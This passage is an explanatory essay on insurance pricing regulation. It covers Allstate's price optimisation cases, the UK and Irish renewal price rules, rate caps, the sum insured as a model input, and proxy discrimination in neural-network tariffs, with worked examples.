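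The Markup described the result as a "suckers list" of big spenders, a phrase that fits the denied discounts better than the large increases. Customers facing large increases were due higher premiums, and in the published examples they would still have paid less than the new model indicated. Their complaint is that others got far more relief. Customers who were due a decrease would have kept paying more than their risk justified. One 36-year-old man paid more than $7,500 for six months when the new model indicated about $3,750, and Allstate proposed to cut only $26. The Markup put the withheld discounts at more than $10.5 million in the first six months. Older customers were especially likely to be due a discount. Of the 16,570 policies whose oldest driver was 63 or over, 70.8% were due one. The median discount due was $163.79, and the median proposed was $1.64.

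The analysis reconstructs the scheme's effect on prices, but it can't establish why the retention models favoured those thresholds. A high current premium may have served as a measure of willingness to pay, or Allstate may have had another reason for a higher limit on expensive policies. The reason did not matter to Maryland's regulator, which disapproved the filing in May 2014 because Allstate's limits on increases did not treat customers with like risk characteristics equally.

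Allstate says it withdrew the filing, and the public record is labelled "withdrawn", but Maryland's insurance administration said the withdrawal came only after the denial letter. Allstate called the journalists' reporting misleading because the plan never went into use, and said the plan was meant to minimise disruption for customers. It did not dispute any specific part of the statistical analysis. Florida's regulators also objected to basing a premium on a driver's "modeled reaction to rate changes", and Georgia rejected a later version. But in 2020 Allstate's plans in at least ten other states mentioned a retention model. Arkansas said its law did not prohibit such a model.

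### The California case

Andrea Stevenson, an Allstate customer for more than 25 years, sued the company over price optimisation in California in 2015. In March 2016 the federal court paused the case so that the state's insurance commissioner could examine the question first. According to Carlton Fields' *Still No Consensus On Price Optimization In Calif* (2016), the court also held that policyholders whose rates are affected by price optimisation suffer a legal injury.

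The method alleged in California differed from the one in Maryland. Allstate's actuaries allegedly chose the multipliers of approved rating factors with elasticity in mind, which is ratebook optimisation. Nobody claimed that Allstate had added a retention score, which California's list of permitted factors does not allow. According to The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 billion*, an actuary at the state's insurance department testified that drivers with more than 39 years of experience, a group unlikely to shop around, received smaller discounts than their costs justified. An actuary for Consumer Watchdog made a similar charge about discounts for good drivers and for customers with several policies. Consumer Watchdog's *Allstate Price Optimization* reports that this actuary estimated the total overcharge at $1.03 billion between 2012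 and 2021.

Allstate denied ever using price optimisation in California and pointed out that the department had approved its plan in 2011. The parties entered mediation in early 2022. In May 2024 the federal court approved a $25 million settlement for more than 1.2 million policyholders, about $20 each before costs. Allstate admitted no liability. According to *Federal Court Approves $25 Million Class Action Settlement* (2024) by Tycko & Zavareei, one of the law firms that represented the customers, the settlement ended a dispute that had been pending in both the court and the insurance department. Allstate agreed not to use price optimisation for private car insurance in the state in future, and filed a new rating plan without any form of it.

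The settlement left the $1 billion estimate untested, and an estimate from one side's expert is weak evidence of the amount. The case is more useful as evidence about input restrictions. If the testimony was correct, every input was on the permitted list, but willingness to pay still affected the price through the size of the multipliers. A supervisor can only detect this by comparing each multiplier with the one that the claims data support.

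### The UK and Irish renewal rules

Since January 2022, the FCA has barred UK home and motor insurers from offering a renewal price above the equivalent new business price, which is what they would charge the same person as a new customer. The rule was aimed at price walking, the practice of raising the price at each renewal for customers who are unlikely to leave. It limits the price and does not mention models or inputs. An insurer can test a quote by recalculating it with tenure set to zero. This comparison is harder if the insurer's pricing network uses the current premium as an input, because a new customer has no current premium.

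Ireland's rule, in force since July 2022, applies one renewal later than the UK's. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Central Bank implements new Insurance Regulations* (2022) explains that an insurer may not charge a customer more at a second or later renewal than it would charge an equivalent customer at the first. Discounts for new customers remain legal. Suppose an insurer charges new customers 400 and wants to charge the same people 500 a year later. In the UK it must renew at 400 or less. In Ireland it may charge 500 at the first renewal, but it may not charge more than that to an otherwise identical customer of ten years.

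Theory gave some reason for the Irish caution. In Thomas's model, charging new customers less than renewing ones intensifies competition, so customers as a group pay less than they would under uniform prices. However, those who never switch pay more, and the effort of switching is a loss to society. A ban would therefore help loyal customers but raise the average price.

Chan and colleagues tested the effect of the British ban using a sample of about 10% of policies from 16 home and 13 motor insurers, covering 2019 to early 2024.

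| | New customer, before | Existing customer, before | New customer, after | Existing customer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | £176.64 | £272.02 | £222.36 | £271.53 |
| Motor | £458.24 | £437.48 | £569.38 | £460.19 |

In home insurance, the gap between existing and new customers' premiums fell from £95.38 to £49.17, entirely because new customers paid more. In motor insurance, new customers already paid slightly more than existing ones, and the gap widened to £109.19. The FCA counts the wider motor gap as a success because existing motor customers are lower risks and had been paying too much for their risk. Expected profit margins support that reading, since they rise much less with tenure after the ban than before.

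These averages mix the effect of the rule with the effects of the pandemic and the inflation that followed. To isolate the rule's effect, the economists measured how much price walking there was in each group of policies before 2022, then checked whether prices changed differently in the groups that had the most. In motor insurance they estimated an average fall of £6.63 per policy, with a range from £0.68 to £12.59. That is a little over 1% of a typical premium, but it contradicts the prediction that a ban would make customers as a group pay more. In home insurance they found no significant effect. The central estimate of the saving in motor insurance over ten years is about £1.6 billion, compared with the FCA's forecast of £2.5 billion.

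The Central Bank of Ireland calculated the ratio of premiums to technical premiums, using data from insurers that covered more than 90% of the market at the time of its original review. A ratio of 1 means the premium equals the insurer's estimate of the cost.

| Years with insurer | Home, 2017–2019 | Home, late 2022 | Car, 2017–2019 | Car, late 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (new customer) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.05 |
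| 1 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| 9 or more | 1.35 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.14 |

The mark-up for long tenure has shrunk a great deal, but in home insurance the longest-standing customers still pay 20% more than new ones relative to cost, mainly because insurers still offer new-customer discounts. The Central Bank concluded that the insurers were complying. However, the late 2022 figures cover only the second quarter after the ban, and the review did not estimate what prices would have been without the ban.

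Neither country forbids insurers from earning different margins on different customers. Chan and colleagues point out that an insurer may set a higher margin for a segment that cares less about price, as long as it prices new and renewing customers in that segment the same way. These customers also renew more often, so average margins can still rise with tenure even if the insurer follows the rule.

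### Must equal risks pay equal prices?

The NAIC recommends that two customers with the same risk profile should pay the same premium for the same cover. The argument behind this has three premises:

1. Differences between premiums should reflect only differences in expected claims and expenses.
2. Customers with the same risk profile have the same expected claims and expenses.
3. A customer's current premium, tenure or habit of comparing offers does not change the expected cost once the insurer knows the risk profile.

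If all three hold, an insurer has no justification for charging the loyal customer more.

The first premise is close to the wording of many American rating laws, but it is not universal. The Central Bank of Ireland notes that neither Irish nor EU law generally ties insurance prices to risk or cost. Airlines and hotels charge what customers will pay, and an insurer can ask why it should not do the same. One answer is that most drivers have to buy motor insurance, so they cannot go without it if every offer is bad. Thomas gives another answer that is harder for insurers to dismiss. Anti-discrimination laws often let insurers use age or disability because they predict claims, and an insurer that also charges for reasons unrelated to claims weakens its case for that exemption.

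The second premise depends on what counts as the risk profile. If it includes every factor in the filed plan, an insurer can make any two customers unequal by filing another factor. In 2014 the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, counted nearly 100,000 "micro-segments" in an Allstate filing in Wisconsin. With groups that small, hardly anyone has an equal to compare prices with. The premise is useful only if each factor in the profile has to be justified by cost, a requirement the NAIC also recommends.

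The third premise is partly false. Tenure does predict claims in motor insurance, and a renewal can be cheaper to handle than a new sale. Thomas also suggests that some customers who tolerate price increases may know they are bad risks and expect worse offers elsewhere. But these points justify using tenure only as far as it predicts cost, which in motor insurance would usually mean a discount for loyalty. The argument therefore supports banning pricing by willingness to pay, but not removing tenure from the claims model.

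### The difficulty with rate caps

Rate capping, an old and common practice, breaks the rule of equal prices for equal risks. When an insurer introduces a new tariff, it limits how much each customer's premium can change at one renewal. Suppose two customers now pay 800 and 1,000, and the new tariff sets both premiums at 1,000. With a 10% cap, the first customer pays 880 after the first renewal, 968 after the second, and 1,000 only after the third. For two years, the customers pay different prices for equal risks solely because their old premiums differed.

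The NAIC accepts this as a temporary deviation. Allstate also described its scheme as a gradual transition, so there must be some other reason to accept ordinary caps but not Allstate's. The white paper suggests that states might require the new price to lie between the current price and the indicated, cost-based price. Allstate's proposed prices would generally have met that condition, so movement towards the cost-based price is not enough to distinguish the two.

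Duration is a better way to tell the two apart. According to the white paper, a cap usually lasts a short time, for example no more than three renewals. One Allstate customer paid $6,149.75 when the new model indicated a price of $1,795.52. If Allstate had repeated its maximum discount of 0.5% at every six-month renewal, the customer would have reached the indicated price after 246 renewals, or about 123 years.

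An ordinary cap also differs from Allstate's in that it applies the same percentage to everybody. Allstate's limit was about 5% for some customers and 20% for others who were due a similar increase. The Academy's objection still applies, because an insurer may choose a uniform 10% cap after studying who would leave at 15%. But a uniform cap does not single out the customers least likely to leave, which seems a sufficient reason to treat it differently, provided that the old premiums were based on cost. If those premiums include a mark-up from years of price walking, a cap on decreases preserves the mark-up for as long as the cap lasts.

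The UK rule deals with this last problem by letting a renewing customer pay less than an equivalent new one, but not more, so insurers can cap increases. Capping decreases can break the rule. If a customer pays 1,200 and the new tariff is 1,000, a 10% limit would give a renewal price of 1,080, which is illegal if a new customer would pay 1,000. American supervisors who follow the NAIC could allow such a cap for a few renewals. One reason to consider this, which the white paper suggests, is that capping one customer's rate may affect what others pay. An insurer that limits increases collects less than its expected costs and may want to make up the shortfall by delaying decreases.

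An insurer can apply either kind of cap without using the current premium as an input to the neural network. The network can estimate the cost from risk factors alone, and the insurer can then apply the cap as a published percentage with an end date.

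## Using the sum insured as a model input

An insurer can price a home without knowing the owner's current premium, but not without knowing the sum insured. Restrictions on the sum insured therefore concern how a model uses it. As an exposure base, the sum insured multiplies a rate that is the same for small and large amounts of cover. As a free input, it can also change the rate. With S for the sum insured, x for the other rating factors and the pure premium as the price, the two uses are:

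exposure base: log price = log S + f(x)

free input: log price = g(x, log S)

Doubling S always doubles the price under the first formula, but under the second it might raise the price by 50% for one home and by 90% for another.

### Fixing the coefficient at 1

The frequency models described earlier already contain a term like log S. That term, log v, is the logarithm of the years of cover and has no β. Actuaries call such a term an offset. *Applications of the Offset in Property-Casualty Predictive Modeling* (Yan, Guszcza and colleagues, 2009) defines it as an extra model variable whose coefficient is held at 1. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) explains that an offset for years of cover causes no difficulty in fitting a GLM. The actuary supplies the logarithm as one more column, and the software estimates the coefficients of all the other columns.

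In a neural network, log S bypasses the hidden layers. The network computes f(x) from the other inputs, adds log S through a connection whose weight stays fixed during training, and then takes the exponential of the sum. Richman treats years of cover this way.

The offset fixes the coefficient of log S at 1 only if S appears nowhere else in the model. If log S is also one of the x variables, a GLM can give it a coefficient of −0.4, which makes the total coefficient 0.6, and a network can learn the same correction in its hidden units. The insurer therefore has to delete S from x, along with any column calculated from it, such as a size band.

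### Two homes

Suppose a home's expected yearly claims are 120 + 0.0004 S, where S is the sum insured. The 120 could come from burst pipes and other small losses that cost the same in any house, for example a 4% yearly chance of a 3,000 claim. The 0.0004 could be a 1-in-2,500 yearly chance that the house burns down and the insurer pays S. Two homes with sums insured of 200,000 and 800,000 then have expected claims of 200 and 440, or 640 together.

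A proportional tariff that raises 640 from a total of 1,000,000 of cover has a rate of 0.64 per thousand. It charges the first home 128 and the second 512, so the first underpays by 72 and the second overpays by 72. If the model can estimate the coefficient of log S, it can match both homes:

coefficient = log(440 ÷ 200) ÷ log(800,000 ÷ 200,000) = 0.788 ÷ 1.386 ≈ 0.57

The next table adds two more homes that follow the same cost formula, without changing either tariff.

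| Sum insured | Expected claims | Proportional tariff | Coefficient of 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 200 | 128 | 200 |
| 400,000 | 280 | 256 | 297 |
| 800,000 | 440 | 512 | 440 |
| 1,600,000 | 760 | 1,024 | 653 |

A single coefficient is still an approximation, and here it undercharges the largest home by 107. Goldburd and colleagues consider coefficients between 0 and 1 often appropriate for insurance data. In their illustration, a coefficient of 0.62 makes a property with twice the cover 54% more expensive to insure. They also recommend using the logarithm of S rather than S, because a GLM with a logarithmic link can only make its prediction grow exponentially with an unlogged amount. An unlogged S could also match the first two homes in the example, but the premium for the 1,600,000 home would be 1,259.

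A neural network with S as a free input could learn the true curve from enough data without anyone choosing a formula. An insurer that wants a readable price could instead have the network produce a fixed amount and a rate per thousand of S for each home. For these homes, the price would be 120 plus 0.40 per thousand.

### How other factors can undo an offset

Suppose that nearly all homes insured for 800,000 have five bedrooms and nearly all those insured for 200,000 have two. An insurer uses log S as an offset and the number of bedrooms as a rating factor. Claims per thousand of cover are 1.00 for two-bedroom homes and 0.55 for five-bedroom homes, so the fitted multiplier for five bedrooms is 0.55. The prices for typical homes are then 200 and 440, the same as with a free input. Doubling S for any one home still doubles its price, so the model passes the obvious test. But it misprices unusual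 homes. A five-bedroom home in a cheap area with a sum insured of 200,000 would be priced at 110, although its expected claims are 200.

Yan and colleagues warn actuaries against applying offsets mechanically, since it is not always desirable for the other factors to make up for a constraint. To prevent the other factors from doing so, the insurer can first estimate all the effects with the sum insured S as a free input, then set the coefficient of log S to 1 and adjust only the general level of the rate, leaving the other effects as they are. This is simple in a GLM but not in an ordinary neural network.

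### Reasons to keep the rate constant

Under a constant rate, two owners with the same type of house in the same street pay the same amount per thousand of cover. Whether this is equal treatment depends on whether premiums are compared with the sum insured or with expected claims. The proportional tariff charges the first home 0.64 times its expected claims and the second 1.16 times.

A premium proportional to the sum insured is also easy to explain. *Premium Foundations* recommends an exposure base that measures the exposure to loss accurately, takes account of industry custom, and is one the customer can understand but not manipulate. Anyone can check a price of 0.64 per thousand, but 120 plus 0.40 per thousand is hardly more difficult. Ease of explanation is therefore mainly an argument against an unconstrained network.

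Inflation is a better argument, at least for the insurer. *Premium Foundations* notes that the amount of cover on commercial property grows with property values, which makes rates per amount of cover less sensitive to inflation. If building costs and sums insured all rise by 10%, expected claims and a proportional price also rise by 10%. With a coefficient of 0.57, the price rises by only 5.6%, and the insurer has to raise its base rate to make up the difference.

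The remaining objection is that a high sum insured often belongs to a rich customer. *Premium Foundations* notes that the amount of life cover people buy may depend on their income and wealth. A network with S as a free input could learn that people with large life policies live longer and charge them less per thousand of cover, so poorer customers would pay a higher rate. In home insurance, too, the free input lowers the bill for the expensive home by 72 and raises the bill for the cheap one by 72.

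### Reasons to let the rate vary

The main reason is that most losses are partial, as in the two-home example. A burst pipe does not cost four times as much to repair just because the house would cost four times as much to rebuild.

The same problem can arise with fixed expenses. The formula in *Premium Foundations* includes them per unit of exposure, which is harmless when the unit is a policy. If the unit is a thousand of cover and each policy costs 30 to run, the two homes' total expenses of 60 become 0.06 per thousand. The first home then pays 12 and the second 48. An insurer can avoid this by adding 30 to every bill in the final pricing step, which doesn't require a free input in the claims model.

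Underinsurance, where the sum insured is less than the property's value, also distorts a proportional price. The reinsurer Gen Re reports that American experts often find sums insured of only 60% of the actual value, and that one German expert put the average shortfall at about 20%. Suppose a building worth 500,000 has a sum insured of 300,000. Its owner pays 60% of the proper premium, but a fire that does 100,000 of damage costs the insurer as much as it would under full cover. Many policies contain a clause that would reduce the payment to 60,000, in line with the lower premium, but Gen Re reports that it has become common for policies to waive such clauses. A free input lets the insurer charge a higher rate on low sums insured. The model then also needs the floor area or something similar to distinguish underinsured buildings from small homes with adequate cover, which it would otherwise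 overcharge.

In the example, the proportional tariff itself encourages underinsurance. The owner of the expensive home saves 0.64 in premium for each thousand of cover they drop, but their expected claims fall by at most 0.40.

A competitor can also exploit the error. If it charges 200 for the cheaper home and 440 for the expensive one, the owner of the expensive home has a reason to switch, and the first insurer keeps the cheaper one, on which it loses 72 a year. If the insurer chose the constant rate itself, no law protects it from this adverse selection.

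### Law, supervisory practice and insurers' own choices

There appears to be no general statutory ban on varying the rate with the sum insured. The closest legal rules concern life insurance.

In Germany, the insurance supervision act requires life insurers to set premiums and benefits by the same principles where the conditions are the same. A parallel provision for mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders, can also apply to home insurance. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, summarise both rules in *Gleichbehandlung beim Abschluss von Versicherungen* (2024). Neither summary mentions the sum insured. The rules require the same principles, not the same rate per thousand, so a fixed charge plus a rate would seem to comply if the insurer applies it to everyone. A network with S as a free input also applies one function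 to everyone, but the insurer would find it harder to state the principle behind a particular price.

Several American states have more specific laws. Maine permits a lower rate for large policies, but the reduction can't exceed the savings in issuing and administering them (Maine Legislature). A 2013 text from the Montana Legislature has the same limit. Idaho (Idaho Legislature) and New Jersey (Justia's *2019 New Jersey Revised Statutes*) apply such a limit to life policies and annuities, among other contracts, and Oregon has a similar clause for life and health policies (Public.Law's *Trade Practices*).

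These laws accept fixed expenses as a reason for a size discount, but not the policyholder's wealth. Suppose expected death claims are 2.00 per thousand and each policy costs 50 a year to administer. A policy for 100,000 then costs 2.50 per thousand and a policy for 1,000,000 costs 2.05, so the insurer may give the larger one a discount of up to 0.45. Now suppose a network shows that people with policies for 1,000,000 have a death rate 20% lower. Their policies then cost 1.65 per thousand, but a size discount of 0.85 would break the rule because it exceeds the savings in expenses. The simplest way to comply is to use log S as an offset in the claims model and add the 50 for expenses afterwards. The clauses limit discounts for large policies but leave open whether an insurer may charge a higher rate for them, for instance because people who know they are ill buy more cover.

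New York's rule is less precise. In FindLaw's January 2026 text, it prohibits unfair discrimination in life insurance rates between people of the same class and equal expectation of life. An insurer could argue that customers with large policies have a different expectation of life from other customers, but the wording alone does not settle whether that would justify a lower rate.

For home insurance in the United States, the restriction comes mostly from supervisory practice. Where rates need prior approval, an insurer that has filed a constant rate per thousand needs the supervisor's agreement before it can switch to a network's size curve. The supervisor may well accept a curve that follows expected costs, because the ban on unfair discrimination requires rates to do so. An offset can also keep an approved curve fixed in the model. Yan and colleagues demonstrate the method with driver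 age. They fix the multipliers of two age groups at 1.05 and 1.25 and estimate the rest with the GLM. For the sum insured, the insurer would enter the logarithm of the approved size factor instead of log S.

Otherwise, the insurer chooses the exposure base, guided by custom. *Premium Foundations* lists both the house-year and the amount of cover as common exposure bases for home insurance. An insurer that measures exposure in house-years and uses the sum insured as a rating factor already treats the sum insured as a free input.

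### The wealth objection and the Australian car case

Wealth is not a protected attribute under Australia's federal discrimination acts, which cover age, disability, race and sex. The objection has legal force there only if a high or low insured value correlates with one of these. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Artificial intelligence and discrimination in insurance pricing and underwriting* (2022), guidance written with the Actuaries Institute, gives the example of an imaginary car insurer. All cars are equally likely to crash, but some are expensive to repair, and the insurer wants to charge their drivers more. Unknown to the insurer, people with a certain protected attribute, Group A, may be more likely to drive these cars.

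The Commission considers the higher price probably lawful. It is not direct discrimination, because the insurer charges for repair costs and not for membership of Group A. Indirect discrimination would require a condition that disadvantages the group. The condition here is that customers must drive a cheap car to get the lower premium, and members of Group A can generally buy one. A person whose disability requires a special vehicle may not be able to, but a court might still find the higher premium reasonable because the repairs cost more.

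The Commission names four assumptions behind this conclusion, and they do not all carry over to the sum insured of a home:

- The rating factor has a clear and intuitive relationship to risk. This holds for rebuilding costs, but much less for a lower death rate among people with large life policies.
- The price follows the difference in risk. The free input meets this condition better than the proportional tariff, which charges the expensive home four times as much for 2.2 times the expected claims.
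- The protected attribute has no direct bearing on risk.
- Customers can change the factor. Drivers can choose a cheaper car next time, but few people will move house for a lower premium, and reducing the sum insured leaves them underinsured.

The case therefore gives good support for charging more when the insured value is higher, but weaker support for any particular way of doing so. It is guidance on an invented example, so a court could decide differently.

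In a second version of the case, the Commission drops the third assumption, so Group A has fewer accidents whatever car its members drive. If the insurer extends its model from repair costs to claim frequency, the expensive car will look safer than it is, because more of its drivers belong to Group A. A home insurer runs the same risk of proxy discrimination when it lets a network use the sum insured freely, because part of the size effect may come from who lives in expensive houses. Where the data exist, the Commission recommends carefully including group membership when building the frequency model, to separate its effect from that of the car.

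## Why deleting a protected attribute does not remove its influence

In the Australian example, the expensive car looked safer than it was because more of its drivers belonged to Group A. The insurer didn't know who belonged to Group A, so it had no protected attribute to delete from its data. The same can happen with any permitted input that is more common in one protected group than in another.

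### Direct, indirect and proxy discrimination, and disparate impact

Direct discrimination in pricing means using the protected attribute itself in the price formula, as in a tariff with a multiplier for men. Deleting the attribute from the formula removes this kind of discrimination.

Proxy discrimination occurs when permitted variables let a model infer a protected attribute and this inference affects prices. The term describes how the model arrives at a price, regardless of who gains or loses. As Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024) point out in *What is fair?*, it need not be intentional, because the inference can happen during model fitting.

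Disparate impact is an American legal doctrine about outcomes. As Huang and Hooker (2026) summarise it in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, a neutral policy is discriminatory if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody uses the protected attribute.

Under the EU's equal-treatment directive, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. A justification requires a legitimate aim and means that are appropriate and necessary. Actuaries often use the same term for proxy discrimination. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) uses it this way and adds that this use is narrow and leaves disparate impact aside.

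### The unawareness price

Let Y be the claims cost of a policy, x the permitted information about the customer and d the protected attribute. The best-estimate price, μ(x, d), is the expected value of Y given both x and d. The unawareness price, μ(x), is the expected value of Y given x alone. An insurer estimates the unawareness price when it deletes d and trains a model on the remaining columns.

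Customers with the same x can have different values of d. The average cost of such a mixed group is the average of its subgroups' costs, weighted by their size:

μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x)

The sum runs over all values of d. The weight P(d | x) is the share of customers with information x who have that value of d. It is also the best available guess about any one of these customers' d, so the price depends on an inference about d. If x reveals nothing about d, the weights are the same for every customer. If x reveals d completely, the weight is 1 for the true value and 0 for the others, and the unawareness price equals the best-estimate price that deleting d was supposed to prevent.

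Training moves a neural network's output towards the average claims of customers with the same x. That average already contains the weights P(d | x), so the network does not calculate them as a separate step, and an auditor who looks for a hidden estimate of d in the code won't find one.

### Two types of car

Suppose that half of an insurer's customers have d = 1. Their expected claims are 200, and those of customers with d = 0 are 100, whatever car they drive. Small and large cars are equally common, but 80% of small-car owners have d = 1, compared with 20% of large-car owners. With d deleted, the prices are:

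small car: 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 100 = 180

large car: 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 120

The car has no effect on claims, yet it changes the price by 60.

| Customer | Share of portfolio | Expected claims | Price with d deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1, small car | 40% | 200 | 180 |
| d = 1, large car | 10% | 200 | 120 |
| d = 0, small car | 10% | 100 | 180 |
| d = 0, large car | 40% | 100 | 120 |

Customers with d = 1 pay 168 on average and the others pay 132, so deleting d only reduces the gap between the groups from 100 to 36. Customers with d = 0 and a small car are treated worst. They pay 80 more than their expected claims because they drive the same kind of car as people from the other group.

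The gap depends on how well car size predicts d. If a share p of small-car owners and 1 − p of large-car owners have d = 1, the gap is 100 × (2p − 1)². It is 4 when p is 60% and 64 when p is 90%.

Lindholm and colleagues define this formally by comparing two portfolios that differ only in how x and d are related. Both have the same expected claims for each combination of x and d, the same proportions of d and the same proportions of x. A pricing rule avoids proxy discrimination if it gives every customer the same price in both. The unawareness price fails this test. At a second insurer, where half the owners of each type of car have d = 1, both cars cost 150. At a third, where customers with d = 1 own most of the large cars and few of the small ones, the small car costs 120 and the large one 180. The owner of a small car would therefore pay 180, 150 or 120 depending only on who else insures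 a small car with the same company.

Deleting a protected attribute d leaves a proxy effect only if the permitted information x helps predict d, and d still helps predict claims once the insurer knows x. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of telematics data, which record how a customer drives. If knowing a driver's sex did not improve predictions of claims based on these data, there would be no proxy discrimination, even if the insurer could infer the driver's sex perfectly from them.

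### More inputs and more combinations

The two-car insurer has one clue about d, but a network may receive dozens of weak ones. Suppose an insurer has ten yes-or-no facts about each customer, and each fact is true of 60% of customers with d = 1 and 40% of the others. Within each group, the facts are independent of each other, and they have no effect on claims. If the insurer uses only one fact, the groups' average unawareness prices differ by 4, as in the formula above. If it uses all ten, they differ by about 30. A customer for whom all ten are true has a 98% probability of having d = 1, and pays 198.

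A GLM with the same ten rating factors would reproduce most of this effect, so the number of inputs matters for both kinds of model. But a GLM tariff usually has fewer inputs, because an actuary has to choose and defend each one. A network can also find combinations of inputs that predict d. Suppose that 80% of diesel owners and 20% of petrol owners in the north of a country have d = 1, that these percentages are reversed in the south, and that the four combinations of region and fuel are equally common. Half the customers in each region and half the owners of each fuel type then have d = 1, so a GLM with region and fuel as separate factors gives both a multiplier of 1 and charges everyone 150. A network can form one hidden unit for diesel cars in the north and another for petrol cars in the south, and charge their owners 180 and everyone else 120.

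*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes models of this kind as "effectively reconstructing the forbidden attribute through neutral features". They reconstruct it only to the extent that doing so improves their predictions of claims. Training on claims does not push a network to distinguish two ethnic groups with the same expected costs, even if it could easily do so.

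### Deleting the proxies one by one

An insurer might try deleting every input that correlates with d. In the example with region and fuel, it would find none to delete, because neither factor correlates with d on its own. In the example with ten weak clues, it would find ten equally suspicious inputs, but deleting one would only reduce the gap from about 30 to 28, because the other nine carry nearly the same information.

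Deleting an input can even create proxy discrimination. In the two-car example, this happens if customers with d = 1 cost more only because they tend to drive further. Expected claims are 250 for high-mileage drivers and 50 for low-mileage drivers, regardless of d. High-mileage drivers make up 75% of customers with d = 1 and 25% of the others, so the group averages are still 200 and 100. Within each group, mileage is unrelated to the type of car. A model that includes mileage sets prices of 250 and 50 and ignores the car, because neither the car nor d adds any further information about expected claims. If the insurer deletes mileage because it correlates with d, the model uses the car instead, and the prices are 180 and 120 again.

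A real portfolio shows evidence of both problems. In *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026) studied motor policies from a large multinational insurer that records its customers' ethnicity but does not use it for pricing. The data cover 165,511 years of exposure around the turn of the century and contain 41,608 claims. One of the five ethnic groups, which the researchers call code 1 to protect the insurer's identity, had a claim frequency of 36.5%, compared with 23% to 26% for the other four.

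A neural network estimated prices with and without ethnicity as an input. Differences between the ethnic groups' average prices accounted for 8.9% of all price variation when the model used ethnicity and 6.4% when it did not. Deleting ethnicity therefore reduced this share by less than a third. Removing the proxy effect as well left 5.3%, because the groups also differ in permitted factors that affect claims.

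Proxy discrimination can be measured by how far the unawareness prices are from the nearest set of prices without it. Here, the squared distance was 0.28% of the variance of the prices. This is small for the portfolio as a whole, as expected when the driver's age and the vehicle have strong effects of their own. But proxy discrimination was much larger for drivers of about 20 in code 1, so a portfolio average can hide a serious problem for a small group.

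Many inputs contributed to proxy discrimination. The largest contribution came from a categorical factor that the researchers disguised for commercial reasons. One of its levels applied to 61% of customers in code 1 and to between 82% and 86% of those in the other groups, a visible difference, but nobody could identify a customer's ethnicity from this factor alone. Two other factors had negative contributions, so they reduced proxy discrimination. The researchers suggest that these may lie between ethnicity and claims, as mileage does in the example above. The attribution describes the fitted prices and does not show what a network retrained without those two factors would charge, but it is a good reason to retrain and measure before deleting any input.

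### A factor that predicts claims in its own right

Smoking correlates with sex and also damages health. Most rating factors suspected of being proxies also both correlate with a protected attribute and affect risk themselves, so a useful definition of proxy discrimination has to separate a factor's own effect on risk from what it reveals about the protected attribute.

Suppose large cars cost more to repair, which adds 40 to the expected claims of anyone who drives one. Everything else is the same as in the first two-car example.

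| | Small car | Large car | Effect of the large car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims, d = 0 | 100 | 140 | +40 |
| Expected claims, d = 1 | 200 | 240 | +40 |
| Price with d deleted | 180 | 160 | −20 |

The unawareness price gives large cars a discount of 20, although a large car makes every customer more expensive to insure. The discount is the sum of a real cost of 40 and a proxy effect of −60. An insurer that tests whether car type predicts claims will find that it does, but that large cars predict lower claims, the opposite of their real effect.

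Under Lindholm and colleagues' definition, the car may stay in the model, and only the weight P(d | x), which changes with the car, must be removed. Following the idea behind the discrimination-free price, the insurer can give both values of d a weight of one half for every car. The small car then costs 150 and the large one 190, and the difference is exactly the extra repair cost.

This correction does not equalise what the groups pay. With d deleted, customers with d = 1 pay 12 more on average. After the correction they pay 24 less, because they mostly own small cars, a difference that the proxy effect had partly hidden. In the mileage example, a model that knows the mileage has no proxy discrimination, but customers with d = 1 still pay 100 more on average.

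Demographic parity, the condition that prices have the same distribution in every protected group, would rule out both results. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) object that this makes a factor's legality depend on the insurer's customers. They imagine two companies that use the same factor, which fully determines expected claims. The factor has a correlation of 0.1 with the protected attribute at one company and none at the other. Under demographic parity, the first company would have to give up the factor and the second could keep it. This is a strong objection to demographic parity as a general rule for insurers, but a weaker one where a legislature wants to equalise what groups pay, as it may for compulsory cover.

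### Indirect discrimination in Europe

The EU's ban on pricing by sex also covers indirect discrimination, as Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023) note in *Insurance pricing*. This part of the ban is limited, because indirect discrimination can sometimes be justified. The European Commission's guidelines accept only true risk factors. If d is sex, car size in the first example should fail this test, because men with small cars cost the insurer the same as men with large ones, and the same holds for women. To discover this, the insurer has to compare small and large cars within each sex, so it needs the attribute that it may not use in the price. Insurers usually know their customers' sex but rarely their ethnicity.

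The large car with the higher repair costs should pass the test. The guidelines cover whether the insurer may use such a factor, but not how much it may affect the price, so it is unclear whether they would prohibit a discount of 20 for large cars.

Britain's Equality Act 2010 also combines a prohibition with exceptions. In *Artificial intelligence putting the 'actuarial defence' to the test?*, Wallens (2024) explains that insurers may use some protected characteristics, such as age, if relevant and reliable data link them to losses. This "actuarial defence" never covers race. Wallens adds that Britain's Black, Pakistani and Bangladeshi residents are disproportionately likely to live in deprived areas, and that living there can affect the premium. A customer's area may also be a real risk factor, such as for burglary, so it raises the same problem as the large car.

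### The American dispute over disparate impact

In the United States, the dispute is about whether state insurance law covers unintended effects at all. Shapo (2020), a lawyer and former regulator, sets out the insurers' side in *Principles of State Insurance Unfair Discrimination Law*. The argument has three premises:

1. State rating laws forbid price differences that expected costs do not support, and allow those that they do.
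2. A factor that predicts losses shows a difference in expected costs. Correlation is enough, and the insurer does not have to prove a cause.
3. Only a legislature may make exceptions on social grounds, and it does so by naming particular factors, such as race or religion.

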